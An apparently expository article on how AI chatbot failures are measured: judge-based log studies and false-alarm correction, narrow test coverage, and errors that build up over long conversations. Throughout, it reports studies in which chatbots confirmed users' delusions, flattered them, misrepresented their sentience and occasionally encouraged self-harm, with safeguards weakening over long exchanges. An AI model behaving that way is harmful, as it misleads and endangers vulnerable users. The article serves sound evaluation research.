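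A judge with a written definition labels conversations one at a time, so it can find a single case in a million, but only of the failure that someone has defined. Clustering can find failures that no one has defined, but it tends to miss rare ones. Both methods are therefore likely to miss failures that are rare and undefined.

### Measured rates

The largest published study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looks for conversations that could leave people less able to run their own lives. It started with 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out plainly irrelevant ones, such as technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The researchers used Clio's clustering to describe what the flagged conversations had in common.

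One scale, "reality distortion potential", measures a conversation's potential to give the user false beliefs. A case is severe if, for example, Claude confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact. Severe cases occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Two other scales cover users who hand their moral judgments or their personal decisions over to the model. For each, the rate of severe cases was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations.

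In one cluster of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", and the users built further suspicions on each reply. WildChat could hardly contain failures like these, in conversations that typically ran to 30 or 50 exchanges or more.

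The rates vary greatly by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one of the three scales, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations. If a developer samples test conversations in proportion to traffic, many of them will therefore be on topics where this failure is least likely. An average over all traffic is also a poor measure of the risk to someone who mostly asks Claude about a relationship.

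Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations with Claude. The figure includes these conversations whether or not Claude did anything wrong, so it shows how often a bad answer would reach someone who would struggle to cope with it.

The harm is called "potential" because a transcript can show that Claude endorsed a false belief, but usually not whether the user went on to act on it. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm within the same conversation. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, in some cases cancelling subscriptions or ending relationships because of it. In 0.018%, the user had acted in a way that seemed contrary to their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think the true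 rates are higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report a regret, and those who still hold a false belief don't know they have anything to report. But the judge could also have mistaken some harmless conversations for harmful ones, and the researchers had only a handful of known cases to check it against.

Users tended to like the flagged conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three scales. Conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief were also rated above average. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that the user had acted or judged something against their own values. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more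 careful answer. Even so, searching for thumbs down is a poor way for a company to find this failure.

The rated conversations also showed an increase over time, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not attribute it to any one cause. New Claude models came out around then, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot.

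OpenAI has published estimates for ChatGPT that count users as well as messages. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), it estimated that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users then, so these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people a week. Like the vulnerability figure for Claude, these estimates describe users' circumstances and don't measure how well the model responded.

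The measured rate depends heavily on whether researchers count users, conversations or messages. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. If those users send as many messages as anyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows such signs. Quoting the message rate as a share of people would understate the number of people affected by a factor of seven. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so their figures can't be compared directly with either of OpenAI's. OpenAI also warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the numbers considerably.

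### When false alarms outnumber failures

Simple arithmetic explains that warning. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, and a judge reads a million of them. Suppose also that the judge flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.5% of conversations without one (its specificity). It flags 450 of the 500 real failures, but it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,500 conversations, which is about 5,000. Only 450 of the roughly 5,450 flags are real, or about one in twelve. Anyone who counted every flag as a failure would report a rate of 1 in 184, about eleven times too high.

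If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Let $p$ be the true prevalence, counted as a share of conversations, and $q$ the share that the judge flags. Write $\mathrm{Se}$ for sensitivity and $\mathrm{Sp}$ for specificity. The flags consist of real failures that the judge caught and false alarms:

$$q = \mathrm{Se}\,p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p).$$

Solving for $p$ gives

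$$p = \frac{q - (1-\mathrm{Sp})}{\mathrm{Se} - (1-\mathrm{Sp})}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, $q$ is 0.545%. Subtracting the 0.5% false-alarm rate leaves 0.045%, and dividing by 0.895 gives 0.05%, the true rate of 1 in 2,000.

The formula subtracts one number from another that is almost the same size, so a small error in the assumed specificity can make the result badly wrong. The table shows the results when the developer assumes a specificity of 99.5% but the judge's true specificity is slightly higher or lower.

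| Actual specificity | Flags per million conversations | Corrected estimate, assuming 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.45% | 5,947 | 1 in 945 |
| 99.50% | 5,448 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99.55% | 4,948 | below zero |

To measure specificity to within 0.05 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to check the judge's work on about 76,000 conversations without failures. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. If the judge caught 80% of failures when the developer assumed 90%, the estimate would be only about 11% too low.

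Having people read some of the flagged conversations is usually cheaper. If they read a random 400 of the 5,450, they would expect to find about 33 real failures, which would put the total among the flags at about 450, give or take 150. The judge also missed 50 failures in this example, but these are among more than 994,000 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of those would be unlikely to include any. The developer would have to estimate the judge's sensitivity separately, from a set of known failures.

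Another remedy is to count a failure only when two judges flag it. If two judges like the one above made their mistakes independently, both would flag only about 25 false alarms in a million conversations, and 405 of the 500 real failures. But judges can make the same mistakes, so the number of shared false alarms would probably be higher. Two judges may also miss different failures. When Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers on WildChat, one flagged 8.1% of user turns and the other 6.1%, but both flagged only 3.7%. The researchers read examples that just one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so requiring agreement would have discarded many real cases.

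None of these academic log studies appears to apply the correction to its judge-based rates. Sharma and colleagues report the share of conversations that their judge flagged, and their error bars account only for the random sampling of conversations. Their judge must be far more specific than the one in the example, since wrongly flagging 0.5% of conversations would already exceed their total of 0.076%. The initial screening also reduces false flags. But 0.076% of the sample is about 1,140 conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated 110,233. If it wrongly rated just 1% of those "severe", these errors alone would account for nearly all of the 1,140.

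The published checks can't rule this out. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and the judge matched those ratings exactly in 74% of cases and came within one step in 96%. By the rule of three, even a perfect record on 50 harmless conversations would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 6%. The screener introduced an error in the other direction. In a test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full judge rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three main scales. Correcting for that would raise the figures by about an eighth. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture and shouldn't be read as a precise measurement. "Under 1 in 1,000" is a fair summary of what the judge flagged, but the true rate could be well below that.

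False alarms mostly stop being a problem where failures are common. Potts and Sudhof reported failures in 63% of older ChatGPT conversations without correcting for false alarms, but a few percentage points would hardly change that result. Disagreement over what counts as a failure can matter more at such rates. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, two researchers each labelled the same 300 WildChat conversations according to whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, and they agreed on 62% of them. Many of the disputed conversations had no real task. If a user types "Hi" and the model asks how it can help, people may disagree about whether it completed the task. Hicke and Tomlinson adjusted the agreement figures to reflect ordinary traffic, but not the completion rates, and they advise reading those rates as a sign of how concrete the user's request was.

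False alarms roughly cancel out in a comparison of two models, but they make the percentage change look smaller than it is. If the failure in the example became twice as common, the number of flags per million would rise from about 5,450 to 5,900, or 8%. A change in what users talk about could cause a similar rise. Using Clio, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV and descriptions of monsters' combat strength in Dungeons & Dragons. If more people looked for jobs or played the game one month, flags would rise even though the model had not changed.

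## Coverage: how testers' conversations differ from users' conversations

The case for expecting coverage failures is a short argument:

1. Whether a model fails depends on the context of the request.
2. The people who build tests produce a narrow range of contexts.
3. Their tests have the same narrow range.
4. So some failures lie outside the tests, however many conversations the tests contain.

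The evidence for the first two premises is fairly good, though much of it comes from exam questions and coding tasks. The third premise is weaker, because developers can deliberately test a model on conversations unlike their own.

### The same question from different accounts

The field evaluation by Wang, Ho and Koyejo directly tests the first premise. In it, chatbots recommended Tesla much less often from users' own accounts than with no account attached. The 800 participants all lived in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Half used ChatGPT and half used Gemini. Each person pasted in 13 prompts. Nine asked for five recommendations each, for example of films or restaurants. Two were medical questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a test of basic moral concepts.

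For all nine requests for recommendations, answers from users' accounts varied more than those from the same models with no account. This variation isn't necessarily a fault, since people have different tastes. More seriously, the accounts between them gave all four possible answers to a medical question with only one right answer. But the researchers had picked benchmark questions on which the models already gave inconsistent answers, so the result doesn't show how often an account turns a right answer into a wrong one.

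Recruiting 800 people for every test is impractical, so the researchers also tried three ways of simulating a user. They put a randomly chosen WildChat user's past conversation before the question ("history"), used the past exchanges most relevant to the question ("retrieval"), or gave the model a description of the user ("profile"). History and retrieval produced less varied answers than real accounts did, while profiles tended to produce more varied ones. Even a simulation that matched the variety of real accounts might not produce the answers real users would get.

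The researchers then ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with a random history attached gave at least one answer that it hadn't given in ten runs without a history. Some of these new answers are due to chance, since ten more runs without a history would also have produced some. Chance is less likely to explain the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were lower with simulated histories and profiles than in any run without them.

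Both models are now old, and all the participants lived in one country. The participants also pasted in the researchers' wording, so the study can't show what happens when people ask in their own words.

### Dialect, weak English and missing information

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) measured how weak English in users' requests affects models' answers. They had a model translate real Chinese writing requests into English several times each, at set levels from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and an LLM judge rated the answers on a five-point scale. For each dimension kept in the analysis, one extra level raised the rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points. Moving from the lowest to the highest level on a single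 dimension would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points, compared with about 0.21 for making the model ten times larger.

The models rarely copied users' spelling mistakes, but they tended to answer poorly organised requests with poorly organised text. However, among requests with similar meanings, those with better grammar got slightly worse answers. "Content" also covers how fully the user develops the request, so part of the effect comes from missing information and has little to do with the user's English.

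Dialect has a larger effect in some older and smaller models. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) looked at questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points when the same questions appeared in Singaporean or African American English. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the drop somewhat, because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses.

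Evidence from coding suggests that the style of a request alone matters little, and that the information in it matters more. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 381 tasks from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model must fix or extend real software. Each task had several versions with the same correct solution. Changing the style, such as from formal to casual, had only small effects, which differed between models. The share of bugs fixed rose by about 8 percentage points when the request included a description of what the software should have done, while instructions for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference.

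Missing information lowered accuracy far more in a randomised study of medical advice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home. Given the full text, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient. Most consulted one of these models in their own words, while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, a lower rate than the control group's.

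The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

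### What test builders write

Kim and colleagues also compared 718 opening requests from developers' real sessions with coding agents to 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated the problem and added at most a minor detail, such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark's statements were that bare. About 87% of the real requests were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark's statements were formal. The difference was unintentional. The benchmark's builders took their problems from GitHub, where developers report bugs to other developers, usually in detail. When Kim and colleagues gave seven models requests that matched the real mix, the models' average solve rate fell by 6.4 percentage points.

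Tests also cover a narrow range of subjects. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents to US occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US jobs. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. The researchers say this is because test builders favour tasks that are easy to specify and check.

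A benchmark with more tasks does not necessarily include more fields of work. WebShop's 12,251 tasks fall in only 8.7% of the fields that the researchers distinguished, while GDPval's 220 tasks fall in 47.8%.

Tests in other areas have similar gaps. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets. They concluded that these people's view of risk leads them to overlook the context, the type of interaction and who the user is. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) found that benchmarks for story writing mostly use short, fixed prompts, while users keep revising their prompts as they explore what a story could become.

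All this evidence comes from public benchmarks and research datasets. Companies' private tests may be broader, but OpenAI has said that evaluation prompts lean towards difficult and adversarial situations, which suggests that private tests also differ from ordinary use.

### Skilled users and novices

The people who build tests may also handle a chatbot differently from most of its users. In the WildChat sample that Potts and Sudhof had a judge rate for users' skill, the most skilled users met a failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. (These figures leave out the Midjourney prompts and the game chat.)

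Skilled users attempt harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. They also question answers and refine their requests. The judge detected this behavior in 93% of their conversations and in under 1% of the least skilled users' conversations. As a result, 59% of the failures in skilled users' conversations were visible in the transcript, compared with 12% for the least skilled.

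Multiplying these figures gives the share of all conversations affected. Skilled users had a visible failure in about 38% of their conversations, and the least skilled in about 3%. Entirely invisible failures were less common for skilled users, at about 14% of conversations, than for the least skilled, at 21%. The remaining failures were partly visible. When Potts and Sudhof adjusted for task complexity and conversation length, greater skill was associated with more success.

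If developers resemble the skilled users, they will meet plenty of failures when they use the model and notice most of them, so they could easily conclude that failures are hard to miss. They will also rarely produce a conversation in which someone asks a simple question vaguely, accepts a wrong answer and leaves, because a developer who gets a poor answer usually rephrases the question.

But the study did not observe developers, so the resemblance is only a guess. The link between skill and visible failure also comes partly from the definitions, because questioning the model's answers both counts as a sign of skill and makes a failure visible. A bad answer may also prompt a user to correct the model, which makes that user look skilled. Models supplied all the ratings, the conversations were all in English, and the newest chatbot in the sample was GPT-4.1 mini.

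### Building a test that is broader than its builders

Testers can include prompts unlike the ones they would type themselves. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes test sets with prompts from three sources. Some are real questions taken almost unedited from places where people ask about the subject. Experts write others to cover situations that real users seldom raise. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps in a grid of subjects, task types and levels of difficulty.

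Developers can also ask users for examples of failures. Surge AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, asked 1,000 people for conversations in which ChatGPT had failed them. One teacher spent 25 minutes trying to extract "section 4" from a PDF. The document contained a short summary of section 4 and the section itself, and ChatGPT gave her the summary without asking which she wanted. A tester who made up this task would probably have specified the full section.

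These methods help, but each has gaps. Real questions come from particular places and may miss what people ask elsewhere. People can report only the failures they notice. Test builders often reuse existing datasets, as some of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees did, and so carry over the choices of whoever made them. Synthetic prompts can fill a gap in the grid only if someone thought to include that dimension.

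The model that writes synthetic prompts may also be weak in the area that needs testing. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model of 2025, struggled to recognise and write in dialects of English. If a developer had used it to write test prompts in Nigerian English, the prompts might not have resembled what Nigerian users type. The third premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Developers can make their tests much broader than their own conversations, but mainly in ways that someone has thought of.

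### When nearby tests don't reveal the failure

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models that fail in an untested context often pass in the tested ones, so a narrow test can miss their failures. The paper's test has 136 families of four simple prompts, such as a request to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The four prompts in a family need the same ability but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. Eighteen models answered each prompt six times.

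The five best models answered correctly 96–98% of the time on a single try. Their estimated chance of getting a whole family of four prompts right, with four tries at each prompt, averaged 86%.

Much of that gap comes from specific prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, had a 97.9% chance of solving a prompt at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of solving it all four times. The figures are close because it failed most of its problem prompts every time. Repeating the other prompts would not have exposed those failures. Chance plays a larger part in most other models, and across all 18 it accounts for about half of the shortfall.

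Failure on one prompt was also a weak sign of failure on the others in its family. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four prompts. For Gemini 4 Carbon, four tries at one prompt per family would expose a failure in about 6% of families, while four tries at all four prompts would expose one in about 20%. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt. That prompt produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced 11 in 324, so a developer who had tested only those three would have had little reason to suspect the fourth.

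These rates don't describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had already made at least one model fail. Misread images account for 73% of the wrong answers, and none of the prompts followed earlier messages. The best models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra had an 83.4% chance of getting a whole family right, and GPT-6.2 Astra has 92.4%.

A simple bound shows how much an untested context can matter. Let $s$ be the share of real use that falls in contexts the test includes, and let $b$ be the upper bound that a clean test puts on the failure rate there. The test provides no bound for the remaining contexts, so the failure rate over all use could be as high as

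$$s\,b + (1-s).$$

Suppose a test of a million independent messages finds no failures and covers 99% of use. At 95% confidence, failures in the covered contexts then affect at most about 1 in 337,000 of all messages, but failures in the untested contexts could affect up to 1 in 100. A larger test of the same contexts lowers only the first limit.

Full coverage is hard because a failure may occur only when several conditions are present at once. For example, a test might consist of 10,000 conversations, spread evenly over 20 varieties of language, 25 subjects, complete and incomplete requests, and accounts with and without memory. The table shows what developers could conclude if this test found no failures.

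| What the failure depends on | Test conversations for each combination | 95% upper bound on the failure rate there |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 500 | 0.6% |
| Language and subject | 20 | 14% |
| Language, subject and completeness | 10 | 26% |
| All four | 5 | 45% |

The model could fail almost half the time for people who write in one dialect, about one subject, with incomplete requests and memory switched on. A test that included all of these conditions could easily have missed these failures.

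### Staff use, outside testers and domain experts

The people who try a model before release may include engineers, other staff who use it for their own work, outsiders who probe it, and experts who test it in their fields.

Staff who use the model for work give it real tasks rather than test prompts, and their accounts build up a history. Kim and colleagues studied bare, casual requests from developers at work, so staff use should expose a model to many similar requests. Staff use is less likely to reveal what happens when someone writes weak English or doesn't know which symptoms to mention, unless some staff are in the same position. There is little public evidence on how closely staff conversations resemble customers'.

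Outside testers can supply situations that staff would not think of. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who face prejudice for attending provincial universities in South Korea tested models for that bias. They drew on discrimination they had experienced and situations they worried about, and one based a scenario on experience as a tutor. But their task was to make the model produce something harmful, and after a first success they quickly developed sophisticated attacks, so their conversations were unlike those of ordinary users.

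Domain experts can recognise wrong answers that other testers would accept, but they are less able to reproduce how a layperson asks. In the study by Bean and colleagues, doctors wrote scenarios that contained everything the models needed, and problems arose when other people had to decide which details to give the models. The models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions were also largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help.

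Bean and colleagues recommend testing with a diverse group of real users before release, which is the most direct remedy for poor coverage. Such tests are small because they are expensive. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses for each model, across only ten scenarios. Even if all 600 were independent and none contained a given failure, that failure could still occur in 1 of every 200 conversations.

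## Failures that build up over a long conversation

A test can cover many dialects, subjects and kinds of request and still miss failures that appear only after a long exchange. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next one, so an early mistake or a slight lean towards flattery can affect everything that follows. Two conversations that open with the same request can therefore end very differently because of one early reply, which is called path dependence.

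A simple model shows how a rare failure can become common. Suppose a reply goes wrong with probability $w$ if the previous reply was sound, and with probability $k$ if the previous reply also went wrong. Over a long conversation, the share of replies that go wrong approaches

$$\frac{w}{w + 1 - k}.$$

Suppose a reply has a 1% chance of being wrong if the previous reply was right ($w$), and a chance $k$ of being wrong if the previous reply was wrong. If $k$ is also 1%, earlier errors make no difference and the share of wrong replies stays at 1%. If $k$ is 50%, the share gradually rises to about 2%, and if $k$ is 95%, it rises to about 17%. With $k$ at 95%, the fifth reply is wrong 4% of the time and the fiftieth 16%. A test of single questions measures only $w$, so its result would be 1% in every case.

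Real models respond to more than their last reply, and researchers have studied three mechanisms that could make errors persist or multiply. A model may imitate its own earlier replies, its instructions and safeguards may weaken as the conversation gets longer, or the user and the model may reinforce each other. The best evidence is for imitation, and most of it comes from ordinary tasks.

### Imitation in ordinary tasks

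*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* measured a drop in models' performance when a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece. Rewording the task accounts for little of this drop. When the models received the same pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance.

Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each task ten times per model. Scores in a model's better runs fell by 16%, while the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models often guessed at missing details, wrote a full answer too early and then relied on it. Path dependence would produce a wide spread like this between runs of the same task.

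*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes part of the drop to the simulated users, who don't correct the model's wrong assumptions. Real users sometimes correct them, but that doesn't always help. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), Huang, Choshen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue 150 real conversations from WildChat. An LLM judge checked 729 of its replies for material wrongly carried over from earlier ones, and found it in 14.3% of the replies and 39% of the conversations. The most common error was keeping to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had corrected it or added new details.

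The researchers then took 96 of the flagged cases and replaced the earlier replies with filler of the same length, such as random Wikipedia passages. The judge no longer found the fault in any of them, so the conversation's length alone probably hadn't caused it. This result was partly guaranteed, though, because a model can't carry over a false fact or faulty code that has been removed.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports similar losses for a newer model. On 107 database tasks whose details arrived in pieces, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full conversation history and 69.2% when the researchers removed its earlier replies. It scored 75.7% when a second model summarized the user's requirements from the user's messages alone and the conversation restarted from that summary.

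The second model was also easily misled. In a small test on maths problems, a related method's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% when the model writing the summary could see the earlier replies. An LLM judge that reads a whole conversation may be misled in the same way.

Most of the earlier text in a conversation does no harm. The researchers took 111 passages from a model's replies in 30 conversations and ran the last turn with and without each one. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference to accuracy. But 16 of the passages each changed it by at least 25 percentage points, when about nine would be expected to do so by chance.

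Developers also cannot solve the problem by deleting all earlier replies. In simulated customer-service calls, three models completed 68–79% of the tasks with the full history. They completed none without their earlier replies, which contained the results of their tool calls.

Reasoning before each answer may help with some tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model that sees its own past errors makes more of them. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), that study found the effect at every model size tested, but not when the models reasoned first. The study used simple tasks, such as looking up numbers and adding them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. This may be because a model can recalculate a sum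 at each step, but a wrong guess about what the user wants is harder to detect.

### Logs from people who were harmed

Conversations about beliefs and relationships have no correct answers to score against, and some last far longer than any of these tests. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families had reported it. The researchers collected some logs through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, which they advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, and journalists referred some participants.

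The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. They read through the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do, such as expressing a delusional belief, claiming that the chatbot has feelings or discouraging self-harm. Gemini 3 Flash then applied the codes to each message.

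In every log, the user treated the chatbot as sentient and expressed friendship or a similar bond. The chatbot also misrepresented its sentience or abilities to every user. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character, and another participant died by suicide.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot soon discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

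These logs can't show how common such conversations are. The participants came forward because of harm, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so every log they kept was certain to contain some. The researchers also had no comparison group of people who had equally long conversations and came to no harm. Flattery appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but it may be common in other long conversations too.

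The shares of messages within the logs are also uncertain. People checked the judge's labels on 560 messages and agreed with 77.9% of them. Half of these messages were chosen because the judge had flagged them, and the other half were chosen at random. In the random half, the judge applied a code 49 times, and the human majority agreed with only 19 of those labels. People also found six cases that the judge had missed, so the judge found about twice as many cases as people did.

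### Who influences whom

In the logs, users and chatbots endorse the same false beliefs, but the chatbot may only have echoed a belief the user would have developed anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to distinguish echoing from influence with a statistical model of almost the same set of messages. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the chance that later messages will too, and the effect fades at a rate estimated from the data. The model has four pathways: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to its own later messages.

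| Pathway | Turns until half the effect has faded | Average increase in the odds of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.5 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot to user | 0.8 | 1.5 times |
| User to own later messages | 2.4 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot to own later replies | 2.5 | 3.0 times |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on its own later replies lasted longer and was larger in total over the conversation. The statistical model also fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's effect on the user. These results support the idea that user and chatbot reinforce each other, but they also suggest that a delusion persists in large part because the chatbot imitates its own earlier replies.

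The analysis shows that some messages predict later ones, but not that they cause them. For example, a persona in the user's custom instructions could keep the chatbot on the same theme for weeks, which would look as if its earlier messages were influencing its later ones. The labels also contain errors. When the judge flagged a user's message as delusional, the human majority agreed 67% of the time. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment on people would be unethical. In the experiments on ordinary tasks, researchers changed the model's earlier replies and its later ones changed too, which does show cause and effect on the model's side.

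### Replaying the conversations with newer models

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used chat logs from 18 people to test 16 models. They cut each log into overlapping stretches of up to 20 messages and looked for ones where the original chatbot clearly showed one of 16 behaviours. Eight researchers reviewed the candidates and kept 589 different stretches.

For each user message in a chat history, the tested model receives the original conversation up to that point and writes one reply. GPT-5.1 judges whether the reply shows the behaviour being tested. The researchers then discard the reply, so the conversation the model receives for the next message contains only the original chatbot's replies.

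The table gives results for some of the models. The "delusional" group covers endorsing a delusion, misrepresenting sentience, misrepresenting abilities, and mystical or science-fiction talk about awakening and consciousness. Lower figures are better in the first column, and higher figures are better in the second.

| Model | Replies with behaviour from the "delusional" group | Replies that discourage self-harm, in the histories chosen for this |
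|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 50.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.0% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but newer or larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o did worse on the delusional group than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Flash-Lite. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5.4. A model could also do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, Qwen3.5-9B seldom showed delusional behaviour, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

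The group average combines behaviours with very different rates. GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o, but it joined in mystical talk in 41.1%. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, so the results don't cover the newest models.

The researchers chose histories that had gone badly, so none of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary use. This selection also makes the original chatbots look worse than they were on average. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet its rerun showed far less delusional behaviour. Resampling a model's worst replies will usually produce better ones. The replays also lacked the system prompts, memory and other context that the original chatbots may have had. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the drop from 86.2%.

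The judge's errors add further uncertainty. *DelusionEval* quotes the 77.9% accuracy from the earlier study, which used Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.1 reached 79.8% on the codes that the two studies share. Errors this frequent could explain small differences between models, but they are much less likely to explain a gap of 35 percentage points, unless the judge's errors differ greatly between the two models' replies.

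### Do safeguards weaken with length?

The researchers tested the effect of length by giving GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that preceded each stretch. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with no extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 extra messages. A test limited to 20 messages would have missed this increase. Some of the messages it answered may not have called for discouraging self-harm on their own, so the increase is more informative than either figure alone.

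However, the two percentages come from different sets of histories. The longer test included only histories preceded by at least 350 messages, and people whose conversations ran that long may have been harder to help. The added messages also contained more of the original chatbot's bad replies, which GPT-5.4 might have imitated.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of conversation length from the model's imitation of its earlier replies, using a regression that controlled for how often those replies had shown the same behaviour. Each extra 100 messages was still associated with about 4 percentage points more delusional behaviour, 6 points more romantic or friendly attachment, and 4 points less discouragement of self-harm or violence. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on replies that facilitated harm.

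The regression counts only earlier replies that showed the same behaviour, and its data have the same uneven mix of conversation histories. A long run of affectionate messages could weaken a safeguard even if no earlier reply had failed to discourage self-harm. Replacing the added messages with neutral text of the same length would help separate the effect of length from that of content. So far, there is fairly good evidence that safeguards weaken over a long troubled conversation, but only weak evidence that length itself weakens them.

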